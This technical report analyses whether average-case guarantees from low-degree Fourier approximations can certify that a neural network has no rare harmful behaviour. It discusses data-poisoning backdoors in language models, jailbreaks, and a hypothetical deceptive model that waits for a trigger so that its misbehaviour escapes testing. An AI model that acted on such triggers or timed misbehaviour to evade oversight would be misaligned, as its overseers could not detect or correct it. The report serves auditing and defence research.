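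The smallest possible non-zero coefficient has a squared weight of (2¹⁻ᴰ)² = 4¹⁻ᴰ. If the tail's squared weight is below this, the tail has no terms, and f equals its low-degree part at every input. For D = 5 the threshold is 1/256, or about 0.4%, so an average measured with ordinary precision can establish a claim about all inputs, as the four-step safety argument required.

The spacing between possible coefficient values also lets a learner recover f exactly, as O'Donnell notes. The learner can estimate each coefficient to within less than half the spacing, then round to the nearest allowed value. With 1,000 features and D = 5, about 70,000 random examples are enough to get every coefficient right with 95% probability. The computation would be heavy, since there are over eight trillion coefficients to estimate. Limiting the number of non-zero terms also spaces out the possible values. O'Donnell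 includes a result that the coefficients of a two-valued function with s > 1 non-zero terms are multiples of 2 to the power 1 − ⌊log₂ s⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

But the conclusion depends on the degree limit being true. Suppose an auditor wrongly assumes that the trigger rule has degree at most 10. The threshold is then 4⁻⁹ = 2⁻¹⁸, and the rule's squared weight above degree 3 is slightly below that. The auditor would conclude that the tail is zero and miss the reversal on all eight trigger inputs.

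A weaker result still holds if the tail is small but the degree has no fixed limit. Kindler and Safra (2004), in *Noise-Resistant Boolean-Functions are Juntas*, prove that a two-valued function with little weight at high degree is close to a junta, meaning that it agrees on all but a small fraction of inputs with a function that depends on only a few input variables. The trigger rule, for example, is close to a junta on its three votes. The theorem helps explain what such a function does on most inputs, but the function may behave differently on the rest.

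### Samples cannot establish the degree

Every guarantee in the last two sections relies on a limit on exact degree, which depends on the value of f at every input. Changing a single output is enough to break that limit. The coefficient on the product of all n inputs is the average of f(x) · x₁x₂…xₙ, and it is zero if f has degree below n. Reversing the sign of f at one input changes this average by 2/2ⁿ, which makes the coefficient nonzero and raises the degree to n. As with the trigger, the change cannot be detected from a sample that omits that input.

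An auditor can, however, use observations to refute a proposed limit on the degree. A two-valued function of degree 5 depends on at most 80 features, so if the auditor finds 81 features that each change the output on some input, the degree is more than 5.

A proof that a function has low degree has to come from how the function is built. For example, a decision tree that checks at most k features on any path has degree at most k. The structure of a neural network gives no such guarantee. Even a single threshold neuron can compute the majority vote of 101 features, which has exact degree 101 although its spectral weight is concentrated at low degree.

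## How rare inputs become common

Without a proven limit on degree, an auditor has only the average guarantee, which allows rare failures like those of the trigger rule. Whether these failures are rare enough depends on how many inputs the model receives, where the inputs come from, and whether anyone is looking for the trigger pattern.

### A billion inputs

The 20-bit pattern has probability 2⁻²⁰, so a billion independent, uniformly random inputs contain it about 950 times. After about 727,000 inputs, it is more likely than not to have appeared at least once.

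Popular models reach this volume quickly. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), so one prompt from each would reach it. The same arithmetic applies to any failure that affects one real prompt in a million, even though real prompts are not random bits.

People also copy prompts from each other, so failures arrive in clusters. If a million random inputs are each submitted a thousand times, the expected number of failures is still about 950. But there is a 39% chance of none, and otherwise they come in multiples of a thousand. A first month without failures is therefore weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it would be if every prompt were different.

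Testing before release can't match this volume. If a developer wants at most a 1% chance of any failure in a billion uses, the failure probability per use must be below about 10⁻¹¹. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 300 billion random tests without a failure, or 300 for each intended use.

A model could exploit this gap deliberately. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that a model usually spends more time deployed than in training. A model that misbehaves at random with a small constant probability could therefore get through training without incident and still be likely to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if it could not tell training from deployment.

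### When the inputs change

This report has so far assumed that inputs in use have the same distribution as the inputs used to compute the average, but in practice the distribution in use changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time. Statisticians call a change in the input distribution covariate shift if the correct output for each input stays the same. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, give the example of medical images, which vary between hospitals with different equipment and patients.

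Let P be the distribution behind the guarantee and Q the distribution in use. Write ρ(x) = Q(x)/P(x) for the factor by which input x has become more likely. If ρ is at most M at every input, then

E_Q[h²] = E_P[ρ · h²] ≤ M · E_P[h²] = M · ε,

where h is the error of the low-degree part and the subscript shows which distribution the average uses. The mean squared error grows by a factor of at most M. By the same argument, the probability of any set of inputs grows by at most M.

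M can be large even when each bit changes only modestly. Suppose each of the 20 pattern bits is correct with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, independently of the others. Each bit is only 1.8 times as likely to be correct as before, but the probability of the whole pattern rises by a factor of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, from 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The plain majority is now wrong on nearly one input in eight.

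The bound is exact here because ρ takes its largest value, 1.8²⁰, at the pattern. The mean squared difference between the trigger rule and the plain majority rises by the same factor, from 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.49.

The shift also changes which low-degree function fits best. Multiplying the majority by 0.76 reduces its mean squared error from 0.49 to 0.43, although it would make the fit much worse under the old distribution. Ma and colleagues explain that, in general, a least-squares fit under the old distribution can be extremely far from the best fit under the new one.

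#### The chi-squared version

M depends on the single input whose probability grew most, even if that input is still very unlikely. Ma and colleagues therefore also consider an average, V² = E_P[ρ²]. This equals the average of ρ over inputs drawn from Q, so it is never larger than M. It is also 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far Q is from P. If the error never exceeds H in size, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

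E_Q[h²] = E_P[ρ · h²] ≤ √(E_P[ρ²] · E_P[h⁴]) ≤ H · V · √ε.

For a set of inputs with probability p under P, the corresponding limit on its new probability is V · √p.

The drawback is that ε now appears under a square root. If P is uniform and an auditor can prove that the error has degree at most D, the hypercontractive inequality limits E_P[h⁴] to 9ᴰ · ε². The mean squared error under Q is then at most 3ᴰ · V · ε, which is linear in ε.

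The chi-squared version is most useful when a shift is spread thinly over many features. The table applies both limits to sets of inputs that had probability 2⁻²⁰ before the shift.

| Shift | M | V² | Limit from M | Limit from V | New rate of an example set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits, each correct with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 127,000 | 19,800 | 12% | 14% | 12% (the 20-bit pattern) |
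| 1,000 bits, each equal to 1 with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ | 21,000 | none | 14% | 5% (more than 575 ones) |

In the second row, an auditor looking at any one feature would barely notice the change, but inputs with more than 575 ones go from less than one in a million to about one in 20.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a family of such bounds that includes both of these. They also show that little improvement is possible without further information. Their worst case multiplies the probability of every input where a model is wrong by the same factor and scales down the rest. Such a precise shift is unlikely to happen by accident, but an auditor who doesn't know where the errors are cannot rule it out.

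#### Choosing the distribution for the average

An auditor who averages over uniformly random feature patterns is using a distribution very different from that of real inputs. Suppose that each of 1,000 features is on in 1% of real inputs, independently of the others. The pattern with every feature off is then more than 10²⁹⁶ times as likely in real use as under the uniform distribution, and V² is above 10²⁹². With values this large, neither bound usefully limits errors in real use.

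Averaging over a sample of real data removes this shift, but any input outside the sample has probability zero under P, so the ratio ρ is infinite there and the guarantee does not cover it. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding noise to the training distribution to widen it. In the extreme, the result is the uniform distribution, which includes every catastrophic input, though many of these may be unrealistic.

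Sampling directly from the new distribution is much better than reweighting old samples by ρ. After the shift to 0.9, 24 random inputs have a 95% chance of including the trigger, whereas 3.1 million were needed for the same chance before. If the old sample contains no trigger input, the reweighted estimate of the failure rate is zero whatever the weights.

Some low-degree methods still work under certain distribution shifts. For example, the method in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) discards outliers that make some low-degree polynomial unusually large, and relies on polynomials that bound the function from above and below.

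### When someone looks for the trigger

Accidental drift is unlikely to shift inputs directly towards those where a model fails, but an adversary does this deliberately. Someone who knows the 20-bit pattern can produce it from any input by flipping at most 20 bits, and from 99% of inputs by flipping 15 or fewer. If one user in a thousand does this for every input they submit, the failure rate is 0.1%, about 1,000 times the rate on uniformly random inputs.

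*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, as a real example of such a shift. The Alignment Research Center adds that users may put more resources into finding jailbreaks than the developer's own testers did, and that jailbreaks often appear soon after a model's release.

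A model might also choose its own trigger. In one of the Center's examples, a deceptive model waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve later. Testers can't produce that input without solving the puzzle, however well they understand the threat.

#### Every set that is not too rare is nearby

The bad inputs may not share a simple pattern and could be scattered in any way. Even then, when inputs have many independent bits, most ordinary inputs are close to at least one bad input. This follows from concentration of measure, which is unrelated to spectral concentration. It means that a quantity that depends only slightly on each of many independent bits is almost always close to its average.

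Let T be any set of inputs with probability μ under n fair coin flips. Let d(x) be the smallest number of flips that takes x into T, and let a be the average of d. Flipping one bit changes d by at most 1, so McDiarmid's inequality applies:

Pr[d ≤ a − b] ≤ e^(−2b²/n) and Pr[d ≥ a + b] ≤ e^(−2b²/n), for any b > 0.

The first inequality limits the average distance. Setting b = a makes its left side the probability that d is 0, which is μ. So μ ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and rearranging gives

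a ≤ √(n · ln(1/μ) / 2).

With 10,000 bits and μ = 2⁻²⁰, the average distance is at most about 263 flips. The right side of the second inequality falls to 1% when b is about 152, so at least 99% of inputs lie within about 263 + 152 = 415 flips of T, or about 4% of their bits, whichever inputs T contains.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, derive the same formula from a theorem that Hamming balls are the sets with the fewest neighbours. For a large number of bits, Hamming balls give a sharper figure of about 355 flips. Simple triggers take far fewer, such as 15 for the 20-bit pattern. The formula is no help for short inputs. With the 23 bits of the trigger rule, it gives 19.9 flips, but 20 are obviously enough.

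Making failures rarer increases the distance only a little, because the distance depends on the square root of a logarithm. With 10,000 bits, the formula gives about 304 flips for a set of probability 1%, 415 for one in a million and 524 for one in a trillion. Going from one in a million to one in a trillion therefore forces an attacker to flip only about 109 more bits, roughly 1% of the total.

#### From geometry to attacks

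*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument from fair coin flips to any input whose parts are independent, whatever their individual distributions. The result also covers any undesired event, not only wrong answers. If the event's probability is at least 1 divided by some fixed power of n, an adversary can raise it to nearly 1 by changing a number of parts that grows roughly like √n.

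The same reasoning applies to training data. A trained model may have only a small chance of having some bad property, such as failing on one chosen input. An adversary who sees all m training examples can make that property almost certain by replacing roughly √m of them, up to logarithmic factors. The replacements can all have correct labels, so checking the labels would not expose the attack.

These theorems prove that a nearby bad input exists, which is different from finding it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives an attack that finds one in polynomial time, again for events that are not too rare. But polynomial time can still be long: for inputs of n = 10,000 bits, 2²⁰ is only slightly more than n^1.5, so even a million blind guesses count as polynomial. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result that finding a hidden 20-bit pattern takes about 524,000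 queries on average.

#### Real inputs are not coin flips

The bits of real inputs are not independent, and Diochnos and colleagues concede that their results do not cover images, voices or other data of practical interest. Whether such data behave similarly is an empirical question, and images appear not to.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a way to test this in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* by searching for a set that contains a given share of a dataset's images but has as few other images as possible close to it. If such a set exists, a classifier could be wrong on exactly that set and still resist most small changes to its inputs.

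Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) improved the search in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, they found a set containing about 5% of the images. Allowing every pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range expanded this set to only 6.3% of the images, compared with 18.1% under the earlier method. They concluded that concentration of measure is not the main reason real image classifiers are easy to fool.

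*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a classifier can resist small changes only if the data for at least one class lie almost entirely in a tiny part of the input space. If the regions for different classes are also well separated, a robust classifier exists. Natural images may well meet these conditions, whereas uniformly random bits are spread evenly over the whole space.

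The objection refutes the claim that every imperfect model must be vulnerable to small changes. It is less reassuring about the models people use, since image classifiers are much easier to fool than the 6.3% figure requires. It also matters less for language models because, while an image attack has to leave the picture looking the same, someone who writes a whole prompt can enter a bad input directly, however far it is from ordinary ones.

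### When an average guarantee is enough

For a two-valued function, the rounded low-degree part is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from P. If the model handles N inputs from a distribution at most M times denser anywhere, and one failure costs at most C, then

expected cost ≤ N · M · ε · C.

An average guarantee is adequate when this product is acceptably small and there is good reason to believe the bound on each factor. Suppose a company uses a rule to approve invoices of up to $50 and sends larger ones to a person. It handles 10,000 invoices a day, and an audit has established that ε is at most one in a million. The company checks a random sample of new invoices every week and is confident that M is below 10. It should expect at most 37 wrong decisions a year, costing no more than about $1,800, so it doesn't need a guarantee about every possible invoice.

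This calculation depends on the $50 limit. With no ceiling on C, even a tiny failure rate gives no useful limit on the expected cost. The Alignment Research Center calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. It puts the destruction of all life on Earth in this category, but classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable.

The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to cause failures. If suppliers discover a reference number that gets any small invoice approved, and put it on 1% of their invoices, the company makes 36,500 wrong payments a year and loses up to $1.8 million. The rule and its ε are unchanged, but M is now at least 10,000.

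## What has been measured in trained networks

The invoice calculation began with a known value of ε, but a language model's ε has to be measured. The most direct measurements come from research on explaining individual outputs, where a few hundred low-degree terms often predict much of how a model responds when random parts of a prompt are missing. Separate experiments show how networks come to treat inputs that were rare or absent in training.

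### Masking parts of a prompt

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) turns a single prompt into a Boolean function. It splits the prompt into n pieces, usually words or sentences, and replaces any chosen subset with a placeholder. Each piece is an input, equal to 1 if it is kept and −1 if it is replaced. The output is a number, such as a film-review classifier's score for "positive" or, for a model that writes answers, how probable its original answer remains after the replacement.

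The Fourier coefficient on a set of words measures their joint effect. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" form a double negative, which SPEX identifies as an interaction. Methods that score words one at a time assign positive sentiment to each of these two words.

A long prompt has too many possible interactions to test them all, so SPEX assumes that only a few are large. It chooses masks that sort the coefficients into a few hundred groups, and it measures only the sum of each group. When one large coefficient dominates a group, SPEX uses further masks to find the set of words it belongs to. Each of these masks either flips the coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, and the pattern of signs identifies the set. Kang and colleagues read the pattern with an error-correcting code, the kind of tool used to recover messages from noisy radio signals. In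 their main experiments, SPEX needed about 16,000 to 43,000 calls to the model for each prompt.

They limited the decoder to sets of at most five pieces because most of the large interactions they saw involved fewer than five. The surrogate therefore has low degree by construction, and the evidence about the model comes from how well the surrogate predicts the model's output.

The tests used 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model tuned to classify sentiment. They also used 100 examples from each of two reading tests with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model from Meta. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP asks for counting, adding or sorting of facts in a passage. Kang and colleagues scored each surrogate g by

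R² = 1 − E[(f − g)²] / Var(f),

where the average and the variance run over random masks that keep each piece with probability ½. A score of 1 means that the surrogate is always right, and 0 means that it does no better than predicting the average output every time.

The table compares SPEX with regressions that include every term up to a given degree. A dash means the regression had too many terms to run.

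| Prompts | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |
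| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | – | – | – | 0.48 |

The regression columns measure spectral concentration almost directly, because the best fit of degree at most d is the low-degree part and its R² is the share of the variance at degrees 1 to d. The spectrum is very concentrated for short film reviews and less so for questions that require several facts, as one would expect if the answer depends on having three or four particular sentences together.

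SPEX kept between 36 and 370 coefficients on average, depending on the task and the prompt length. Its surrogate has degree at most 5, so its error is at least as large as the squared weight above degree 5. For the longest reviews, that weight is therefore at most 29% of the variance, on average. The true share may be much lower, because the error also includes small low-degree terms that the search missed. But 29% is about 76,000 times the tail of the trigger rule, so these measurements are far too imprecise to detect a rare reversal.

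### Fewer calls to the model

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *ProxySPEX* that the subsets of a large interaction tend to be large interactions too. If three words have a large joint coefficient, for example, the pairs among them usually do as well. On reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one member from a leading interaction were also among the leading interactions.

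Decision trees are good at finding such hierarchies because they split on one input at a time. ProxySPEX masks random parts of the prompt, fits a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, and computes the exact Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees. Keeping about 200 of the largest coefficients is enough to preserve the accuracy. ProxySPEX matches SPEX with roughly a tenth of the calls to the model, and its R² is about 15% to 25% higher than a method without interactions achieves.

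Butler and colleagues tested prompts of 256 to 512 words for reviews and DROP, and 64 to 128 sentences for HotpotQA. The Llama models had either three or eight billion parameters, as the main text and appendix give different figures. Both sizes are small by 2026 standards. A fourth test used captioned images and CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

They concede that the trees do badly when large interactions lack large subsets. The 20-bit pattern detector fits the hierarchy, because every subset of its 20 bits has a coefficient of the same size. But trees fitted to masks that never contain the whole pattern have no examples of it to learn from.

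One case study by Butler and colleagues comes closer to the features of the four-step safety argument. They switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads (components that move information between words) in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 questions about American history. Using the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep gave better accuracy on 111 other questions than using the heads' separate effects. Interactions within a layer also carried more of the squared weight in later layers. In normal use, however, all 96 heads are on, and random switching produces that pattern with probability 2⁻⁹⁶.

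### What an R² score leaves open

R² measures mean squared error relative to the variance of f over random masks. An R² of 0.9 therefore means a mean squared error of 0.1σ², where σ is the standard deviation of f. By Markov's inequality, the error can reach 10σ on at most 0.1σ²/(10σ)² = 0.1% of masks. A surrogate that is exactly right on 99.9% of masks and wrong by 10σ on the rest reaches this limit. For a 100-word prompt, 0.1% of the masks is more than 10²⁷ masks.

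The user submitted only the unmasked prompt, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ under the mask distribution used for the average. For eight words this is one in 256, so a sample of 10,000 test masks would contain the full prompt about 39 times. For 100 words it is 8 × 10⁻³¹, so an error of a trillion standard deviations on the full prompt would lower R² by less than a millionth.

Prompts close to the full one hardly affect the score either, because almost all the inputs used to compute it are missing about half their words. A random mask of a 100-word prompt keeps between 35 and 65 words in 99.8% of cases, and the chance that it keeps 90 or more is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

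Other explanation methods use different weights, and this changes which method looks best. SHAP, a popular way of dividing credit among inputs, fits its values mainly to masks that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing. On the longest reviews it scored an R² of −17.31, far worse than predicting the average. This shows that SHAP predicts badly on half-empty reviews, but it doesn't measure how well SHAP describes intact ones.

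### The removal test

Kang and colleagues also ran a test that starts from the full prompt. The surrogate picks the r pieces whose removal it expects to change the output most. The tester removes them and records

|f(full prompt) − f(reduced prompt)| / |f(full prompt)|.

Butler and colleagues used the same measure and found the surrogate's exact best choice of pieces by integer programming. These pieces changed the output over 20% more than pieces picked by their individual effects. This evidence is useful because it concerns real behaviour near the real prompt, where R² puts almost no weight.

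But the score depends only on what the surrogate selects for removal, not on its predictions. Suppose a 23-word prompt has three words that act as votes and 20 that form the trigger. The output, as a function of the mask, is then the trigger rule with a pattern of twenty 1s. If the surrogate is the plain majority vote, its R² is 0.999996, and there is only a 1% chance that any of 10,000 random test masks leaves the trigger intact.

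On the full prompt, the surrogate predicts 1 but the model returns −1. When used to choose two words to remove, the surrogate selects two of the votes, predicting that the output will fall from 1 to −1. The model's output instead rises from −1 to 1. This change has size 2, the largest possible, so the surrogate gets a perfect score even though its predictions were wrong both before and after the removal. The test already records the model's output on the full prompt, so comparing it with the surrogate's prediction would have exposed the error.

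A surrogate fitted to prompts with about half their words missing can sometimes give a useful clue about the full prompt. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley heads away from the five people, and added a remark that pulling the lever might cause strain. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly 11.8% of the time. The surrogate gave negative weight to many words in the last sentence, which contains a harmless remark about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%.

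Each of these measurements covers a single prompt and its masked versions. If the prompt doesn't contain a trigger phrase, neither do its masked versions, so even a surrogate that fits all of them exactly (R² = 1) would give no information about the trigger. An auditor would have to start from a prompt that contains the trigger.

### Later methods

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, an improvement on ProxySPEX. It computes interaction scores from the fitted trees much faster and can add an estimate of what the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. The error is still a mean squared difference, here between the estimated and true interaction scores.

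The added estimate is attractive for an auditor because it targets what a surrogate leaves out. It would make the scores exact if all 2ⁿ masks were used, but it is noisy with fewer. For interactions among k inputs, the bound on its variance grows like nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of masks, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. With 100 inputs and interactions among five of them, the number of masks would have to be well above 100 million. The correction therefore needs the most masks at high degree, where a rare exception has its weight.

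Interactions are unnecessary for some purposes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B relies on for arithmetic word problems, scoring each head separately. This method, with 300 evaluations across all 1,024 heads, did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 evaluations across 96 heads. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the evaluations its inventors had used, but the result suggests that finding the main parts of a mechanism is easier than accounting for everything the mechanism does.

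*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions a different piece of evidence, Kang and colleagues' finding that the leading interactions on HotpotQA overlap with the sentences that human annotators marked as necessary. The annotators did not say how those sentences combine. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that people would recognise the interactions as an explanation, which premise 2 of the safety argument requires an auditor to be able to do.

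Butler and colleagues cite theoretical work by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, who argue that a few interactions can reproduce a network's output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input, not just on average. All 2ⁿ interactions together always reproduce these outputs because the expansion is exact, so the substantive claim is that a few are enough. The proof assumes that interactions above some order have no effect at all. This assumption limits the network's exact degree, and a sample of masks cannot establish such a limit.

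### Inputs that training never showed

Networks may rarely learn high-degree exceptions if they prefer low-degree functions, and there is good evidence that they do, at least on small problems. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) trained networks with one input bit frozen at 1, then tested them with that bit free to vary.

The main task had 11-bit inputs. The first three bits point to a position among the other eight, and the correct output is the majority vote of the three bits starting there, or of fewer if the position is near the end. When bit k is frozen during training, xₖ is always 1, so no network can distinguish a term that contains xₖ from the same term without it. A network that always learns the shorter version ignores xₖ and treats every input as if xₖ were 1.

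For a two-valued function, the resulting error depends on the Boolean influence of bit k, which is the fraction of inputs at which flipping the bit changes the output. This influence equals the sum of the squared weights of the terms that contain xₖ. A network that ignores the bit is right whenever xₖ = 1. When xₖ = −1, it is wrong on a fraction of those inputs equal to the influence, and each mistake has a squared error of 4. Half the mean squared error is therefore ½ · ½ · 4 times the influence, which equals the influence.

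Abbe and colleagues froze each of the eight non-pointer bits in turn and repeated every experiment 40 times. For an ordinary network with four hidden layers and for a Transformer, the design behind most language models, the measured error closely followed the frozen bit's influence. MLP-Mixer showed the same trend with a constant offset. With bit 6 frozen, MLP-Mixer gave the constant term and the x₆ term equal weight, whereas the other two networks gave the constant term clearly more weight.

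In the majority vote of three, each bit has influence ½. A network trained only on inputs with x₁ = 1 would be wrong on half the inputs with x₁ = −1. In the trigger rule, each of the 20 pattern bits has influence 2⁻¹⁹. If one of them always had the wrong value in training, the trigger would never appear. A network with this bias would then learn the plain majority and err only on the eight trigger inputs.

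#### Minimum-degree solutions

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea from single frozen bits to any missing region of inputs. Many functions fit the training data perfectly and differ only on that region. Among these, the minimum-degree solution, which is always unique, has the least squared weight at the highest degree, then the least at the next degree, and so on down.

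Some simple models provably learn an approximation of the minimum-degree solution. One is a random-features model, a network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights while only the output weights change. The proof requires a suitable activation function, many inputs and a target that depends on only a few of them. A version of the result also holds for certain linear networks with a frozen bit. In experiments with 15 inputs, Transformers also came very close to the minimum-degree solution.

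One of their examples is the majority vote of three with a gap in the data: the first two voters never both vote −1. The minimum-degree solution is

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃),

which has degree 2 where the true rule has degree 3. It agrees with the majority on all six inputs in the training data. When the first two votes are both −1 it equals 2x₃ − 1, although the majority is −1 whatever the third voter does. So it outputs 1 when x₃ = 1, which is wrong, and −3 when x₃ = −1, which has the right sign but is far too large.

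A low-degree solution can still make very large errors outside the training data. If the target is the product of 15 bits and training covers only inputs with at most six bits equal to −1, a theorem of Abbe and colleagues implies that the minimum-degree solution has a squared loss above 3,003², or about nine million.

Abbe and colleagues found that very large learning rates and some other designs weaken the bias, putting more weight on high-degree terms. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) shows that the bias can fail when inputs take more than two values. In one example, the correct output is always 1 and x₁ is always 1 in training, but a random-features model learns ⅗ + ⅖x₁ instead of the constant 1. The paper's Transformers also sometimes learned higher-degree solutions. This exception matters for applying the results to language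 models, because real features vary in strength.

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) proves that if d hidden variables generate all the data, a polynomial of degree at most d can match any task on every input that occurs, however many bits each input has. An auditor working with real data might therefore find that a polynomial of very low degree matches the model. The polynomial need not match the model on any other input, and a strange prompt may well be such an input.

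### A few hundred documents

A network's preference for low-degree functions determines how it fills gaps in its data, but does not stop it from learning an exception that the data contain. Abbe and colleagues proved in 2022 that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot efficiently learn certain functions whose output is very sensitive to noise in the inputs. Their result applies to functions with most of their weight at high degree, such as the product of many bits. It does not apply to the trigger rule, because noise affects that rule almost exactly as it affects the plain majority.

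Language models can learn to behave differently on rare inputs from very little training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed a small number of poisoned documents into the training text, meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, but 100 were not.

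The number of poisoned documents needed barely changed with model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The second figure is 1.6 parts in a million, close to the one input in a million on which the trigger rule differs from the majority. This share was enough to install the behaviour, though it would barely affect any average over the training text.

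Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that switches a model's output from English to German. They found it again when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and there the trigger made the model comply. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger seldom had the same effect. Further training on clean text weakened the language switch only slowly.

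These experiments used deliberately planted triggers, so they provide little evidence about how often rare behaviour arises by accident. They do show that a rare exception can survive training on a huge amount of ordinary text.

Whether a planted trigger has high degree depends on the choice of inputs. If the inputs are single characters, the degree is high because recognising a phrase requires many characters to match at once, as in the 20-bit pattern. If the auditor's list has one feature for "the phrase is present", the trigger becomes an interaction between that feature and whatever the model would otherwise have done, and may have degree 1 or 2. An auditor who checks all small interactions could then find it, but this depends on the list containing that feature.

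### Features that autoencoders can miss

Researchers usually produce a list of features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features from a long list it learns. Training adjusts the list to reduce the average squared reconstruction error while keeping few features active at once.

That average creates the same difficulty as the mean-square guarantee. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction p of inputs and contributes a vector of length a when active. If no other feature can replace it, omitting it adds about p · a² to the average error, or a² · 10⁻⁶ when p is one in a million. Omitting a feature that is active on 1% of inputs but contributes a vector only a tenth as long adds a² · 10⁻⁴. When the list is limited, including the weaker, more common feature therefore reduces the average error a hundred times as much.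 *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported a pattern of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet: the rarer a concept was in the training data, the longer the list had to be to include a feature for it.

If no input in the autoencoder's training data activates the feature, the incentive to include it is zero. A developer can raise p by adding examples of whatever seems dangerous. This works for known dangers, such as requests about weapons. For an unknown trigger, the developer doesn't know which examples to add, and enumerative safety was supposed to cover problems nobody had thought of.

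A longer list would not settle what the features do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that recorded activations may leave the effect of an intervention completely undetermined. A set of n₀ different activation vectors spans at most n₀ − 1 directions of variation. If the model has more dimensions than that, some direction is perpendicular to every difference between the recorded vectors. Adding a term that depends only on movement in that direction to the model's later computation changes nothing on the recorded data. But the term can be chosen to produce any result when an intervention moves the activations in that direction.

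The argument does not apply when the activations spread over every dimension, which is more likely with more data. Where it does apply, an auditor can still intervene on the model and observe the result, as SPEX does with words and ProxySPEX does with attention heads. But the auditor must choose which interventions to try, and is unlikely to choose one that tests a feature missing from the list.

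### Rare behaviour that protects people

Rare behaviour may also be what keeps a system safe. Suppose three badge readers vote on whether to open a door, with −1 for "keep it locked", and a “fire” pattern across 20 sensor bits indicates a fire. The system follows the majority unless that pattern appears, and then it always opens the door.

This rule differs from the plain majority on four of 8.4 million inputs, those where there is a fire and the vote is to stay locked. Its squared weight above degree 3 is at most 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, half the limit for the trigger rule. If an auditor replaced the system with its low-degree part, the approximation would be excellent on average but would leave people locked in during a fire. Language models need similar exceptions. For example, a model that normally declines to discuss drug doses might rightly discuss them with a user who describes an overdose in progress.

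The low-degree bias makes such exceptions fragile. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the minimum-degree solution does not depend on any input variable that never varied in training. If no training example included a fire, the fire sensors would not affect the output of a network that learned this solution. The developer has to supply examples of the emergency, and the poisoning results suggest that a few hundred might be enough, although Souly and colleagues did not test protective exceptions.

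Neither the rarity of a deviation nor its degree indicates whether it is harmful, so an auditor who finds one has to look at what it does. Methods that remove rare behaviour without first finding it have the same problem, including those aimed at backdoors that no efficient test can detect. They may also remove the fire exception unless the designer explicitly protects it.

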